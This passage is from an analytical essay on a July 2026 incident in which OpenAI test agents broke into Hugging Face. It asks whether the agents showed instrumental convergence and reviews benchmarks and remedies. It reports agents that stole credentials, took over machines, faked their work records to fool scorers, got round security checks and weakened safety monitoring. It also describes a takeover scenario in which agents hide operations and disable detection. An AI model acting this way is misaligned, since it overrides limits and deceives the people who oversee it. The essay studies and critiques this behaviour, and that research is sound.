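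The agents also improved their tools, which is roughly what Bostrom means by technological perfection. The message board became so crowded that its main listing was hard to use, so on 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox, but no other agent wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time it spread. By 13 July, about 19,500 messages had used mailboxes. Agents also built an automatic system that sent regular signals to the board, so that the others would know exactly when a restart had interrupted it.

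The evidence for cognitive enhancement is weaker. The agents sought information and pooled what they learned, which fits part of Bostrom's description. But Wijk and colleagues don't describe any agent trying to make itself more intelligent by changing the model it ran on.

Goal-content integrity hardly came up, because nobody tried to change the agents' goals. The agents weren't especially protective of those goals, either. Many put their own tasks aside for group projects, and other agents persuaded a few to give up their chance of passing.

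Self-preservation fits the agents' behavior worst. Many agents risked or ended their own runs for the group. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped within five minutes, apparently because they had tried a dangerous experiment on their own equipment, though Wijk and colleagues didn't confirm this. No more than four agents stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. Some agents also tried to force restarts, which would have returned their own memory to an earlier state.

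Dramatic language can mislead. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth's objection to writing that agents "sacrificed themselves", and would prefer the style of an accident report. The agents used the word "sacrifice" in their own messages, but that doesn't show that ending a run meant to them what death means to a person.

These runs are evidence against the agents having an urge to survive, but much weaker evidence against Bostrom's thesis that survival is valuable to an agent to the extent that it helps achieve the agent's goal. An agent that thinks it has a 1% chance of passing gives up only that chance by ending its run. Even an agent that expects to pass has no use for survival once its only task is over. ExploitGym was therefore a poor place to look for self-preservation. An agent whose goal lasted for years would have far more reason to protect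 itself.

Resistance to correction follows from several items on Bostrom's list, although it isn't on the list itself. A person who corrects an agent may switch it off, change its goal or take away its resources. The July agents showed little resistance when they lost access to Hugging Face. One noticed that a credential had expired, considered making a new one and decided to wait. Another thought the service was overloaded and also waited. A third told the board that its credential no longer worked.

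This was a mild test, however, because the agents had lost a tool but nobody had told them to stop, and at least one didn't realise that people had intervened. The large group that stopped on 12 July apparently had no warning and so no chance to resist. During the attack, agents often looked for ways around automatic security checks, usually when a check blocked their next step. They also tried to falsify the records of their own work, mostly to mislead the scorer and rarely to mislead people. OpenAI agents later weakened the company's safety monitoring, which is closer to resisting oversight, although OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for these cases.

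### Does the survival of the group count?

A defender of the strong claim could say that a single run is the wrong unit to examine, because nearly all the attacking agents were copies of one model. If an agent's work can continue in another copy, the end of its own run may matter little to it.

Some of the agents' behavior supports this view. PHASEONE10841 handed its research to a successor, which called PHASEONE10841 a predecessor. After the restarts began, agents seem to have saved copies of their notes on the board to avoid losing them. They often gave the good of the "collective" as a reason for taking risks.

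But the agents weren't copies in the sense the argument needs. Each had its own score, and most had different tasks, so one agent's pass didn't count for another. Preserving the group served an agent's original goal only if the group might help that agent, and the group could no longer help an agent that had ended its run. That agent's concern for its peers was a separate motive, which may have come from its training in collaboration.

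The agents also did more to preserve their work than to preserve the group. They copied notes and tools because others could use them. Wijk and colleagues describe no comparable effort to stop people from shutting down the board or to keep more agents running. After most of the coordinators stopped on 12 July, activity on the board fell sharply.

No behaviour could count against the claim if an agent that protects itself is evidence of self-preservation and an agent that gives up its run is evidence of group preservation. Researchers could reasonably test whether agents value the continuity of their group, but they would first have to define the group and predict how its members would act if they valued its survival. For example, they might predict that agents would spend effort protecting the board from deletion even when it no longer helped any of them with a task.

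### Paperclips and genies

The day after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Miessler (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Was a Mini Paperclip Maximizer*, compared the attack to a famous thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible destroys humanity to get more iron. Miessler argues that the AI does what it was asked but ignores limits that seem too obvious to mention. He thinks an instruction to pass a test should carry the unspoken condition that the agent mustn't do things it isn't supposed to do along the way.

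Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, compare AI agents to a genie that grants wishes literally. They write that an agent asked to save money on a phone plan might cancel the plan. They call the gap between what people say and what they mean the "Genie coefficient" and want developers to measure it. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), Schneier describes a genie as "bound to obey and indifferent to whether the wish was wise".

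Both comparisons show how a harmless goal can lead to harmful means, which is all the weak claim requires. But the July agents disobeyed their instructions. Miessler wrote that OpenAI had told the model to succeed "at any cost", but the instructions allowed only one method. A genie that took them literally would have worked on the specified flaw until its time ran out. A measure of how well agents guess unspoken wishes could miss this failure, because the agents broke an explicit instruction.

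The paperclip comparison works better if we take the agents' goal to be a passing score and the instructions to be only a clue to how the scorer works, which is roughly how the agents treated them. The comparison is still imperfect because each July agent needed only one pass, unlike a paperclip maximiser, whose goal has no end point.

### Misaligned means or misaligned ends?

One view is that the models' means were misaligned, because they used forbidden routes, but their ends were not, because they acted only to complete the task they had been given. This distinction seems to come from Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the AI safety group Encode. ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, takes it from a commentator called prinz, who was reposting Calvin. Prinz took some comfort from the fact that models at large for days had, as far as anyone knew then, only looked for test answers.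 Calvin sounded less comforted, telling KQED that the attack was a "really remarkable and, I think, fair to say scary event".

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that the agents were safe. Haggstrom points out in *Going rogue* that a paperclip maximiser also keeps the goal it was given, and is catastrophic because it pursues that goal so competently. Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He replies to people who say the model was only doing what it was told that this is how misalignment was always going to work.

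It's also doubtful that the agents were pursuing the goals OpenAI had given them. OpenAI wanted to know whether an agent could exploit a particular flaw. The agents were trying to pass, and many were prepared to do so by disguising cheating as honest work, which would have defeated the purpose of the test. No one had asked them to look after their peers, either. Whether seeking a pass counts as a misaligned goal depends on whether the intended goal was the exercise itself or the score that was supposed to measure it.

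According to ndurner, the researcher Herbie Bradley argued that a case of reward hacking doesn't imply the much more dangerous properties of instrumental convergence. He added that developers had already solved smaller versions of the problem, such as models cheating on coding tests, and that he expected them to fix new versions too.

Bradley is right about the strong claim. An agent can cheat on a test without any tendency to protect itself or resist correction, and nobody has shown that the July agents had such a tendency. But reward hacking can involve instrumental reasoning. An agent that edits a test file to pass is reward hacking in one step. The July agents were reward hacking too, but they used stolen credentials, a hijacked application and another company's servers to do it, and nearly every stage was a subgoal they had set for themselves.

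ndurner goes further than Bradley and writes that the models "showed none of that", referring to self-preservation, resisting correction and acquiring resources. This was in July, before Wijk and colleagues had published their investigation. It still looks fair for self-preservation, but it was already wrong about resources, since the agents had stolen credentials and taken over machines. For correction, the evidence is too weak to say.

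### Were the agents "rogue"?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the word "rogue". In a post that Common Dreams quoted, she wrote that such terms stop people from telling autonomy apart from a faulty reward function in a task that the AI was directed to do and given access for. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she argues that the word is convenient for OpenAI because it makes the models sound unstoppable and draws attention away from basic engineering that would have prevented the attack. Newport, in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?*, also blames OpenAI's sloppiness, and is not surprised that systems built for hacking did so.

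Khlaaf's argument about responsibility is strong. OpenAI ran the test, left a path to the internet and dismissed an alert in June. None of that depends on what the agents wanted, and a company can be fully responsible for an attack that its agents planned and carried out without being asked. But a faulty reward function doesn't fully explain the attack. The agents had no reason to attack Hugging Face under the real scorer, and they knew they didn't have permission.

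Some of the disagreement is only about vocabulary. Alexander cites the policy researcher Samuel Hammond, who defines a truly rogue AI as one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that definition, the July agents were misbehaving but not rogue. They broke into other computers, but their models kept running on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI could still stop them. Alexander asks whether an AI in this situation would resist being turned off if a shutdown would prevent it from getting a good score. That is a much better test of the strong claim than whether the agents meet a definition of "rogue".

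### Halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, drew the most alarming conclusion. Writing in August for herself and not for METR, she said that compared with typical reward hacks of six months earlier, in which a single agent edited its tests or found a file of answers, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

After readers questioned this, she added an explanation on 30 August. The takeover she has in mind would begin inside an AI company. Agents would set up a hidden operation on the company's computers and weaken the systems that might detect it. They could then draw in newer, more capable models, while the company and eventually governments came to rely on them. She expects leading agents to be able to set up the hidden operation within about six months, by the end of February 2027, but she didn't predict a takeover by then.

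"Halfway" depends on what is being measured, and Cotra names several things that she thinks would have to increase: the number of agents, how well they cooperate, how ambitious and long-term their goals are, and how much they deceive. The July attack was a huge advance in the number of agents and their cooperation, but they were still pursuing test scores, and their deception was mostly aimed at a scorer. Cotra accepts that the agents weren't trying hard to be stealthy or to carry out a long-term plan, but she thinks they easily could have if they had been focused on fooling people.

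She and Bradley differ most on that last step, and the July records can't settle the disagreement. Agents that try to fool a scorer for a few days may never develop plans that last for months. But an agent doesn't need a long-term goal to resist correction. Like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, an agent that cares only about today's score has a reason to interfere with anyone who would keep it from getting that score. The July agents rarely faced that situation, so their good behaviour when they lost access is only slightly reassuring.

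### Tests of instrumental behaviour

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) deliberately put many agents in that position in a controlled experiment with seven simulated office tasks. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of budget, and the agent can ask for an extension or take credits from another team without approval. In another, somebody is about to shut down the machine the agent is using, and the agent can ask for more time or interfere with the shutdown controls. A program checks what the agent did, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

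The researchers made eight versions of each task and ran ten models three times on each version, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The table gives the number of shortcuts in each version, calculated from the totals and differences the researchers report.

| Version of the task | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
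| Same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, but the rule is vague | 14 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Same, with critical stakes described in existential terms | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

Comparing the two permitted versions gives good evidence for the weak claim. Permission was the same in both, but the models took the shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. A habit of taking shortcuts regardless of their value wouldn't produce that difference.

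Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate from 2% to 18%. Models couldn't finish without the shortcut when the procedure was blocked, but when it worked they completed about 99% of their tasks, so a shortcut could add very little to their chance of success. Their behavior depended on whether the shortcut would help, and telling them that success was critical made no difference.

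The individual runs look like a smaller version of what happened in July. The researchers judged that 83 of the 86 cases were real attempts to use a shortcut for the task. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant rules. When the budget task was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

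GPT-5.5's response was the more common one. When the official procedure was blocked, the models did not take a shortcut in 82% of runs, whereas an agent that gave no weight to outside harm would have taken any it found. The established users of the July board showed far less restraint. However, the benchmark's agents worked alone on short tasks, and nobody offered them a ready-made way in.

The results also varied between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took shortcuts in about 17% of their runs and accounted for two-thirds of all the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. But each model had only 21 runs with the official procedure blocked. If the runs were independent, a model that takes shortcuts 13% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of taking none in 21 runs. An early version of Opus 4.6 had also broken into an outsider's machine in January after losing its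 target, so a clean record in these runs is only limited reassurance about how a model will behave elsewhere.

The experiment provides less evidence about the strong claim. The tasks have different goals, but each offers its own kind of shortcut, so the results can't show that agents with different goals converge on the same means. Three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the cases. One of these was the task about the machine due for shutdown, which resembles self-preservation, although the agent needed the machine to finish its work. The other four tasks, including one in which agents could secretly leave notes for their own future sessions, produced only 13 cases in total. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that the behaviour doesn't by itself confirm the convergence thesis, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

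Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also describe earlier attempts to test the thesis more directly. One is InstrumentalEval, which Yufei He and colleagues introduced in the 2025 paper *Evaluating the paperclip maximizer* to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues consider it narrow, and think it measures a mixture of what models can do and what they tend to do. A difference between types of training would in any case be better evidence of where instrumental behaviour comes from than of how many goals lead to it.

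Another 2025 study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, found that models often sabotaged a shutdown during simple maths tasks. A follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suggested that much of this behaviour came from unclear instructions about whether allowing the shutdown or finishing the task had priority, rather than from self-preservation. In a third study, Mia Hopman and colleagues found little scheming in realistic settings, though the rate was very sensitive to wording that encouraged the model to act independently.

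### What would separate the claims?

Examining one incident more closely won't settle the strong claim, because different motivations can produce identical behaviour, as turntrout observes in an online essay. An average over many tasks isn't enough either. Suppose agents resist correction in 5% of runs across a hundred different goals. They might resist in 5% of runs with every goal, or in every run with five goals and never with the other 95. Both cases give the same average, but the second contradicts the strong claim because the behaviour depends almost entirely on the goal.

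A better experiment would give identical agents different goals in the same environment. Some might translate documents, while others repair software or sort photographs. All would have the same opportunities to gain access, copy themselves or interfere with a shutdown. A person would interrupt half of the runs before the work was finished and the other half after it was finished and saved.

If agents resisted the early interruption with most of the goals but accepted the late one, that would be strong evidence of convergence for instrumental reasons. If they resisted with only a few goals, the weak claim would be enough to explain it. If they resisted the late interruption just as often, even though it could no longer hinder their goals, they would probably have learned a habit of resisting or come to value staying on for its own sake.

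## What would stop the escalation?

Under the decision rule p(a) − λh(a), an agent with λ at zero has no reason to leave Hugging Face alone. Raising λ would penalize outside harm, but only as h(a) measures it, and designers have to choose that measure before they know which actions the agent will consider.

### Charging for side effects

A list of forbidden acts would soon prove incomplete, since the July agents used flaws nobody had known about. Researchers have therefore looked for general measures of how much an agent disturbs its surroundings.

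Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed one called relative reachability in 2018. It compares the situations that are still reachable after the agent acts with those that would have been reachable if it had done nothing. If R(x, s) is how easily situation s can be reached from x, on a scale from 0 to 1, the charge is the average over all s of

max(0, R(x₀, s) − R(x, s))

where x is the situation after the action and x₀ is the one that inaction would have produced. Smashing a vase is expensive because nothing the agent does later will bring the vase back. Moving the vase costs almost nothing.

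By this measure, an agent would incur a large penalty for deleting a company's only copy of a database. It might incur none for copying the company's private code, because the company still has the code and can arrange its files however it likes. The theft adds to the penalty only if the designers' description of the world includes who has read the code.

Alexander Turner developed a second measure, attainable utility preservation, in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Designers pick some auxiliary goals, even arbitrary ones, and penalize the agent for changing how well it could pursue them. Suppose an agent could expect to score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 on three such goals if it waits, and 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1 if it steals an administrator's password. The changes are 0.4, 0.3 and 0, so stealing the password carries an average penalty of about 0.23, even though nobody told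 the agent that stealing passwords is bad.

This penalty suits the July attack fairly well, because the agents kept collecting credentials and machines that would have been useful for almost any goal. But it is based on power, which is only loosely related to harm. Reading a stranger's medical records may not help with any auxiliary goal, so it could incur no penalty, while installing a legitimate debugging tool would incur one. Researchers have tested both measures mainly in small simulated worlds, where a program can calculate what an agent could still achieve. For an agent with a command line, another model would have to estimate this instead.

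Any measure that compares an action with doing nothing also has a problem with groups of agents. If 600 agents are already attacking a company, one more changes very little, so the penalty for joining could be close to zero. The July agent that gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue would have been partly right under such a measure.

### Choosing less hard

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit harm without measuring it. Her quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, starts with a trusted range of actions, such as those a human expert might take, and a probability for each. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by its original probability.

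No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted range. So for any kind of harm, including kinds the designers never considered,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted range

Suppose q is 0.01 and one in a thousand actions in the trusted range is a break-in with a harm of 1, so the range's expected harm is 0.001. The quantilizer's expected harm is then at most 0.1, which means the chance of a break-in is at most 10%.

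The quantilizer reaches that limit only if all the break-ins rank in the best hundredth of actions. On a solvable task they might not, because good honest exploits would fill most of that hundredth. On an impossible task, no honest action can pass, so every break-in that might help ranks above all the honest actions. Impossible tasks therefore push a quantilizer towards its worst case.

Even then, an agent with a 10% chance of breaking in is much better than one that always takes the best break-in it can find, but 10% is still far too high for an experiment the size of OpenAI's. If 20,000 agents each made one such choice, about 2,000 would break in. To expect no more than one break-in, the designers would need a range of actions in which only one in two million is a break-in, and they couldn't confirm that by checking a few thousand examples.

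The guarantee also weakens when an agent chooses repeatedly. An agent that quantilizes at each of two steps can make a two-step plan 10,000 times as likely as it was in the trusted range. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions but assumes that costs are independent. That assumption fits the July events poorly, because the harm from posting a stolen password depended on what other agents did with it.

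*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, and raises the question of where trusted ranges would come from. If designers used a model's own past runs, and 1% of those probed systems outside the scope, those runs could make up the entire top 1% on an impossible task. A quantilizer sampling from that top 1% would then probe every time. Records of careful human testers would contain fewer such probes, but they would rarely contain a solution to the hardest tasks. The factor of 1/q also limits how often rare good solutions appear, so an exploit found in one in a million human attempts would appear in at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's.

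Another option is to filter out unsafe answers before choosing one. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines a system that discards answers that fail a learned safety check, then picks the highest-scoring of the rest. As the number of candidates grows, an unsafe answer that got past the filter becomes more likely to outscore every safe one. Under some conditions this becomes almost certain, even if the filter's mistakes become extremely rare. Limiting how strongly the system selects for high scores keeps the problem from growing but doesn't remove the unsafe answers that passed the filter.

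*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects limiting how much an agent optimises because this would make the agent worse at everything, including what its users want. The objection is even stronger for a test like ExploitGym, which OpenAI ran to measure the most its models could do.

### A respectable way to fail

Changing the tasks may be easier than changing how agents choose. A developer could start by removing impossible tasks, but it would first have to identify them. OpenAI could drop all 198 tasks that none of its models had solved. That would leave only tasks that some model had already solved, so the test would be much less useful for measuring a model that was better than its predecessors.

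The alternative is to keep the doubtful tasks and give credit for showing that one can't be done. The size of the credit matters. Suppose 35% of tasks are impossible, a correct report of impossibility scores 1, and a mistaken one costs nothing. An agent that sees only a 10% chance of solving a task would do better to declare it impossible immediately, for an expected score of 0.35. If a mistaken report costs 3, reporting pays only when the agent is more than 75% sure. An agent that is 95% sure can then expect

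0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80

from an honest report, which beats even a break-in with a 30% chance of leading to a pass. The earlier charge of 0.05 for leaving the scope didn't achieve that.

The scorer would need a way to tell which reports are right. A person could have checked PHASEONE10841's argument that its task was impossible. Other arguments will be harder to check, and if the scorer accepts any plausible one, agents can exploit that too.

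Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested a related idea without changing any scores. Eight models from five companies attempted nine programming problems with faulty tests, which rejected valid solutions or contained wrong data. Agents had either a tool for reporting faults to an independent authority, a written policy that prohibited cheating, both, or neither. A separate group had only a one-line instruction not to cheat. Each model tried each problem five times under each condition. Gomez counted a run as cheating if the agent wrote in an expected answer instead of computing it, or altered the tests.

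| What the agents had | Runs with cheating, out of 360 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 85 (23.6%) |
| One-line instruction | 61 (16.9%) |
| Reporting tool | 54 (15.0%) |
| Written policy | 35 (9.7%) |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 19 (5.3%) |

Together, the tool and the policy reduced cheating about as much as expected if they act independently. The tool alone left 64% of the cheating and the policy alone left 41%, so both should leave about 26%, or a rate of around 6%. The agents solved about as many problems with both measures as with neither, so they weren't cheating less simply because they gave up.

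Agents rarely filed reports, but 153 of the 154 they filed named the real fault. Without being asked, agents seldom mentioned faults in their submitted answers, even though their reasoning and code comments showed that they had often noticed something wrong. Similarly, in July some agents saw no way to reach a human and didn't look for one.

The experiment can't show how much the tool contributed, because agents given the tool were also told that reporting was always better than gaming the tests. Gomez included only models that had cheated at least 8% of the time in a first round, and all 19 remaining cases came from two Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often with either measure alone than with neither. The problems were also solvable, and cheating on them didn't harm any outsiders.

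A reporting channel might work less well among agents that can talk to each other. Gomez cites an experiment by Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors. The July agents had learned to fake parts of their own records, so they might also have faked evidence for a report. Reports also help only if someone acts on them. The staff who handled the 27 June alert had a fairly accurate account of what the agents were doing but let the run continue.

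A channel might still have helped with the agents' biggest mistake. Gomez suggests that if an agent had described the scorer it imagined, a person reading the description could have corrected the agent. If an agent had learned that no judge would read its record, it would have had no reason to attack a company to deceive a judge, although it might simply have submitted the flag it had computed.

### Telling agents where the limits are

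OpenAI found that break-ins during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with a production set-up instead of the bare one it uses for research models. This is the largest effect anyone has reported for a remedy.

In this comparison, OpenAI changed both the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task) and the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its run). A different harness might give an agent fewer chances to misbehave regardless of its instructions, so we can't conclude that better wording produced the drop. Testing all four combinations of old and new prompt and harness would separate the two effects.

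OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives neither the number of runs nor the starting rate. Its technical report attributes the result to the ChatGPT set-up in one passage and to the set-up of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. The starting rate matters in a large experiment. If 20% of agents would compromise a system with the bare set-up, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.2%, or 40 agents out of 20,000. In July, a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers.

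The July agents also had a clear limit in their instructions, but they ignored it. They treated the limit as information about the scorer, and an agent that cares only about passing can satisfy such a rule by making a forbidden approach look like the permitted one. The Codex instructions encourage agents to stay within bounds and prevent harmful actions, which gives them a reason to hold back that has nothing to do with the score. It is not known whether this difference explains any of the hundredfold drop.

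Wang and colleagues tested different wordings more directly in their ROGUE-AI replications of reported incidents. For each of five models, they took the cases in which it had most reliably caused harm and changed one thing at a time. In the Replit case, for example, the most informative note told the agent that running the tests would wipe the live database.

| Change | Sessions with harm, range across the five models |
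|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Note of equal length that doesn't mention the hazard | 83–98% |
| Note that states the fact but not its consequence | 58–82% |
| Rule restated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Note that states both the hazard and its consequence | 1 in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |

Restating a rule did little, while spelling out the consequence helped every model. When a safe way to finish the task was added, harm stayed at 67% or more if the agent had to find it for itself, but fell to between 17% and 60% if the task description included it. As in Gomez's experiment on reporting, agents rarely took a good option that nobody had pointed out.

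The best time for a warning varied between sessions. Wang and colleagues went back to the harmful step in 208 sessions and had the model choose again with a warning added, either in the first tool output or in the last one before that step. Either warning at least halved the rate of harm in 53 sessions. Only the early warning did so in 19 sessions, and only the late one in 6. Anthropic, by contrast, had found that a reminder worked much better immediately before an action than a few turns earlier. The best timing may therefore depend on what the warning says or on whether the agent has already settled on a plan.

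These warnings mostly help when an agent doesn't know about a hazard. In the decision rule, they raise the agent's estimate of the harm, h, which changes its choice only if λ is above zero. Most of the replications Wang and colleagues used for the notes had no attacker and involved an ordinary hazard that the agent had overlooked, whereas the July agents knew they were breaking into a real company. Some models went ahead even after seeing the hazard. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, and even a late warning didn't halve the rate of harm in those sessions. Somebody also has to know about a hazard to write the warning, and nobody running ExploitGym expected to need one about Hugging Face.

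### Changing what training rewards

If training rewarded agents for going outside their scope, as OpenAI found in its records, the natural remedy is to stop rewarding it. But the model then learns nothing from an impossible task unless training also rewards it for correctly reporting that the task is impossible.

A developer can withhold rewards only from the cheating it detects. Suppose 100 passing attempts in a batch use a shortcut, 90 openly and 10 in disguise, and a checker catches 95% of the open cheats and 10% of the disguised ones. On average, 4.5 open cheats and 9 disguised ones still earn a reward. Rewarded cheating has fallen by more than 85%, but two-thirds of what remains is disguised, up from a tenth. If the model's next batch of cheats has that mix, about 97% of those the same checker misses will be disguised.

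Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for expressing an intention to cheat in its chain of thought, it learned to keep cheating without saying so. This is a good reason to score only what agents do, and not their reasoning, so that developers can still check the reasoning for signs of cheating. Developers can also keep one detector out of training and use it only to check whether cheating has really declined.

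The July agents weren't in training, yet Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of those in their transcripts were clearly interested in tampering with their records, because they expected a judge to read them. More than 15% of the assignments from PHASEONE10841's successor concerned this tampering. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed reached the logs that its scorers and monitors read, but Wijk and colleagues found faked outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. To check an agent's method, a scorer needs a record that the agent can't alter.

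A more radical approach is to stop rewarding early steps for a result that comes much later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes myopic training, in which the developer updates the model only on outcomes within a short horizon. One version rewards a step according to whether an overseer approves of it. If an agent probed a package store and obtained its file hours later, it would get no reward for the probe unless the overseer thought probing was a good idea. The paper cites experiments by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues in which this method prevented language-model agents from learning multi-step cheats. But it depends on the overseer's judgement, and an overseer may reject a clever, honest step because its value isn't yet apparent.

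On 26 August, OpenAI said it was extending its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders also reward agents for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI was also building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to keep to their original permissions when they encounter new tools, exposed passwords or persuasive agents. At the time, it had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

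These plans closely match the July failures, which is a strength, but a model could learn to refuse stolen Hugging Face passwords without becoming more careful about outsiders in general. A convincing test would use temptations unlike any in the training exercises. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents weakened its safety monitoring. These cases suggest that related problems continued, but they are evidence about the new training only if the agents ran on models that had received it.

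Mythos 5.1 behaved much better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated hacking tests, although the comparison doesn't show which change in training was responsible. Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions in about one run in three, which would be far too often for thousands of agents with internet access.

### Less time and fewer shared tools

Shorter runs would give stuck agents less time to look for forbidden routes, but they would also reveal less of what a model can do. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task in each hour of honest work. It will solve 93% of such tasks within 12 hours, so a 12-hour limit would barely affect the result. If the chance is only 2% an hour, it will solve 22% in 12 hours and 77% in three days. The limit therefore distorts the measurement most on the hardest tasks, which matter most to a developer trying to find out whether a model is dangerous.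 Releasing the budget in stages, with a review of each stuck agent before it gets more, would preserve more of the measurement but take up reviewers' time.

Shared storage is easier to give up, because agents need software packages but don't need to leave anything where other agents can find it. Giving each agent its own read-only copy of the packages would keep agents from using the storage to exchange messages, although an agent might fail a task because its copy lacked something nobody had expected it to need.

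Better isolation and monitoring would help regardless of why the agents attacked. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

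Isolating agents can even add to the pressure on them if nobody adjusts their tasks, as the spreadsheet exercise of 8 May showed. When developers close off a connection, they need to check which tasks depended on it.
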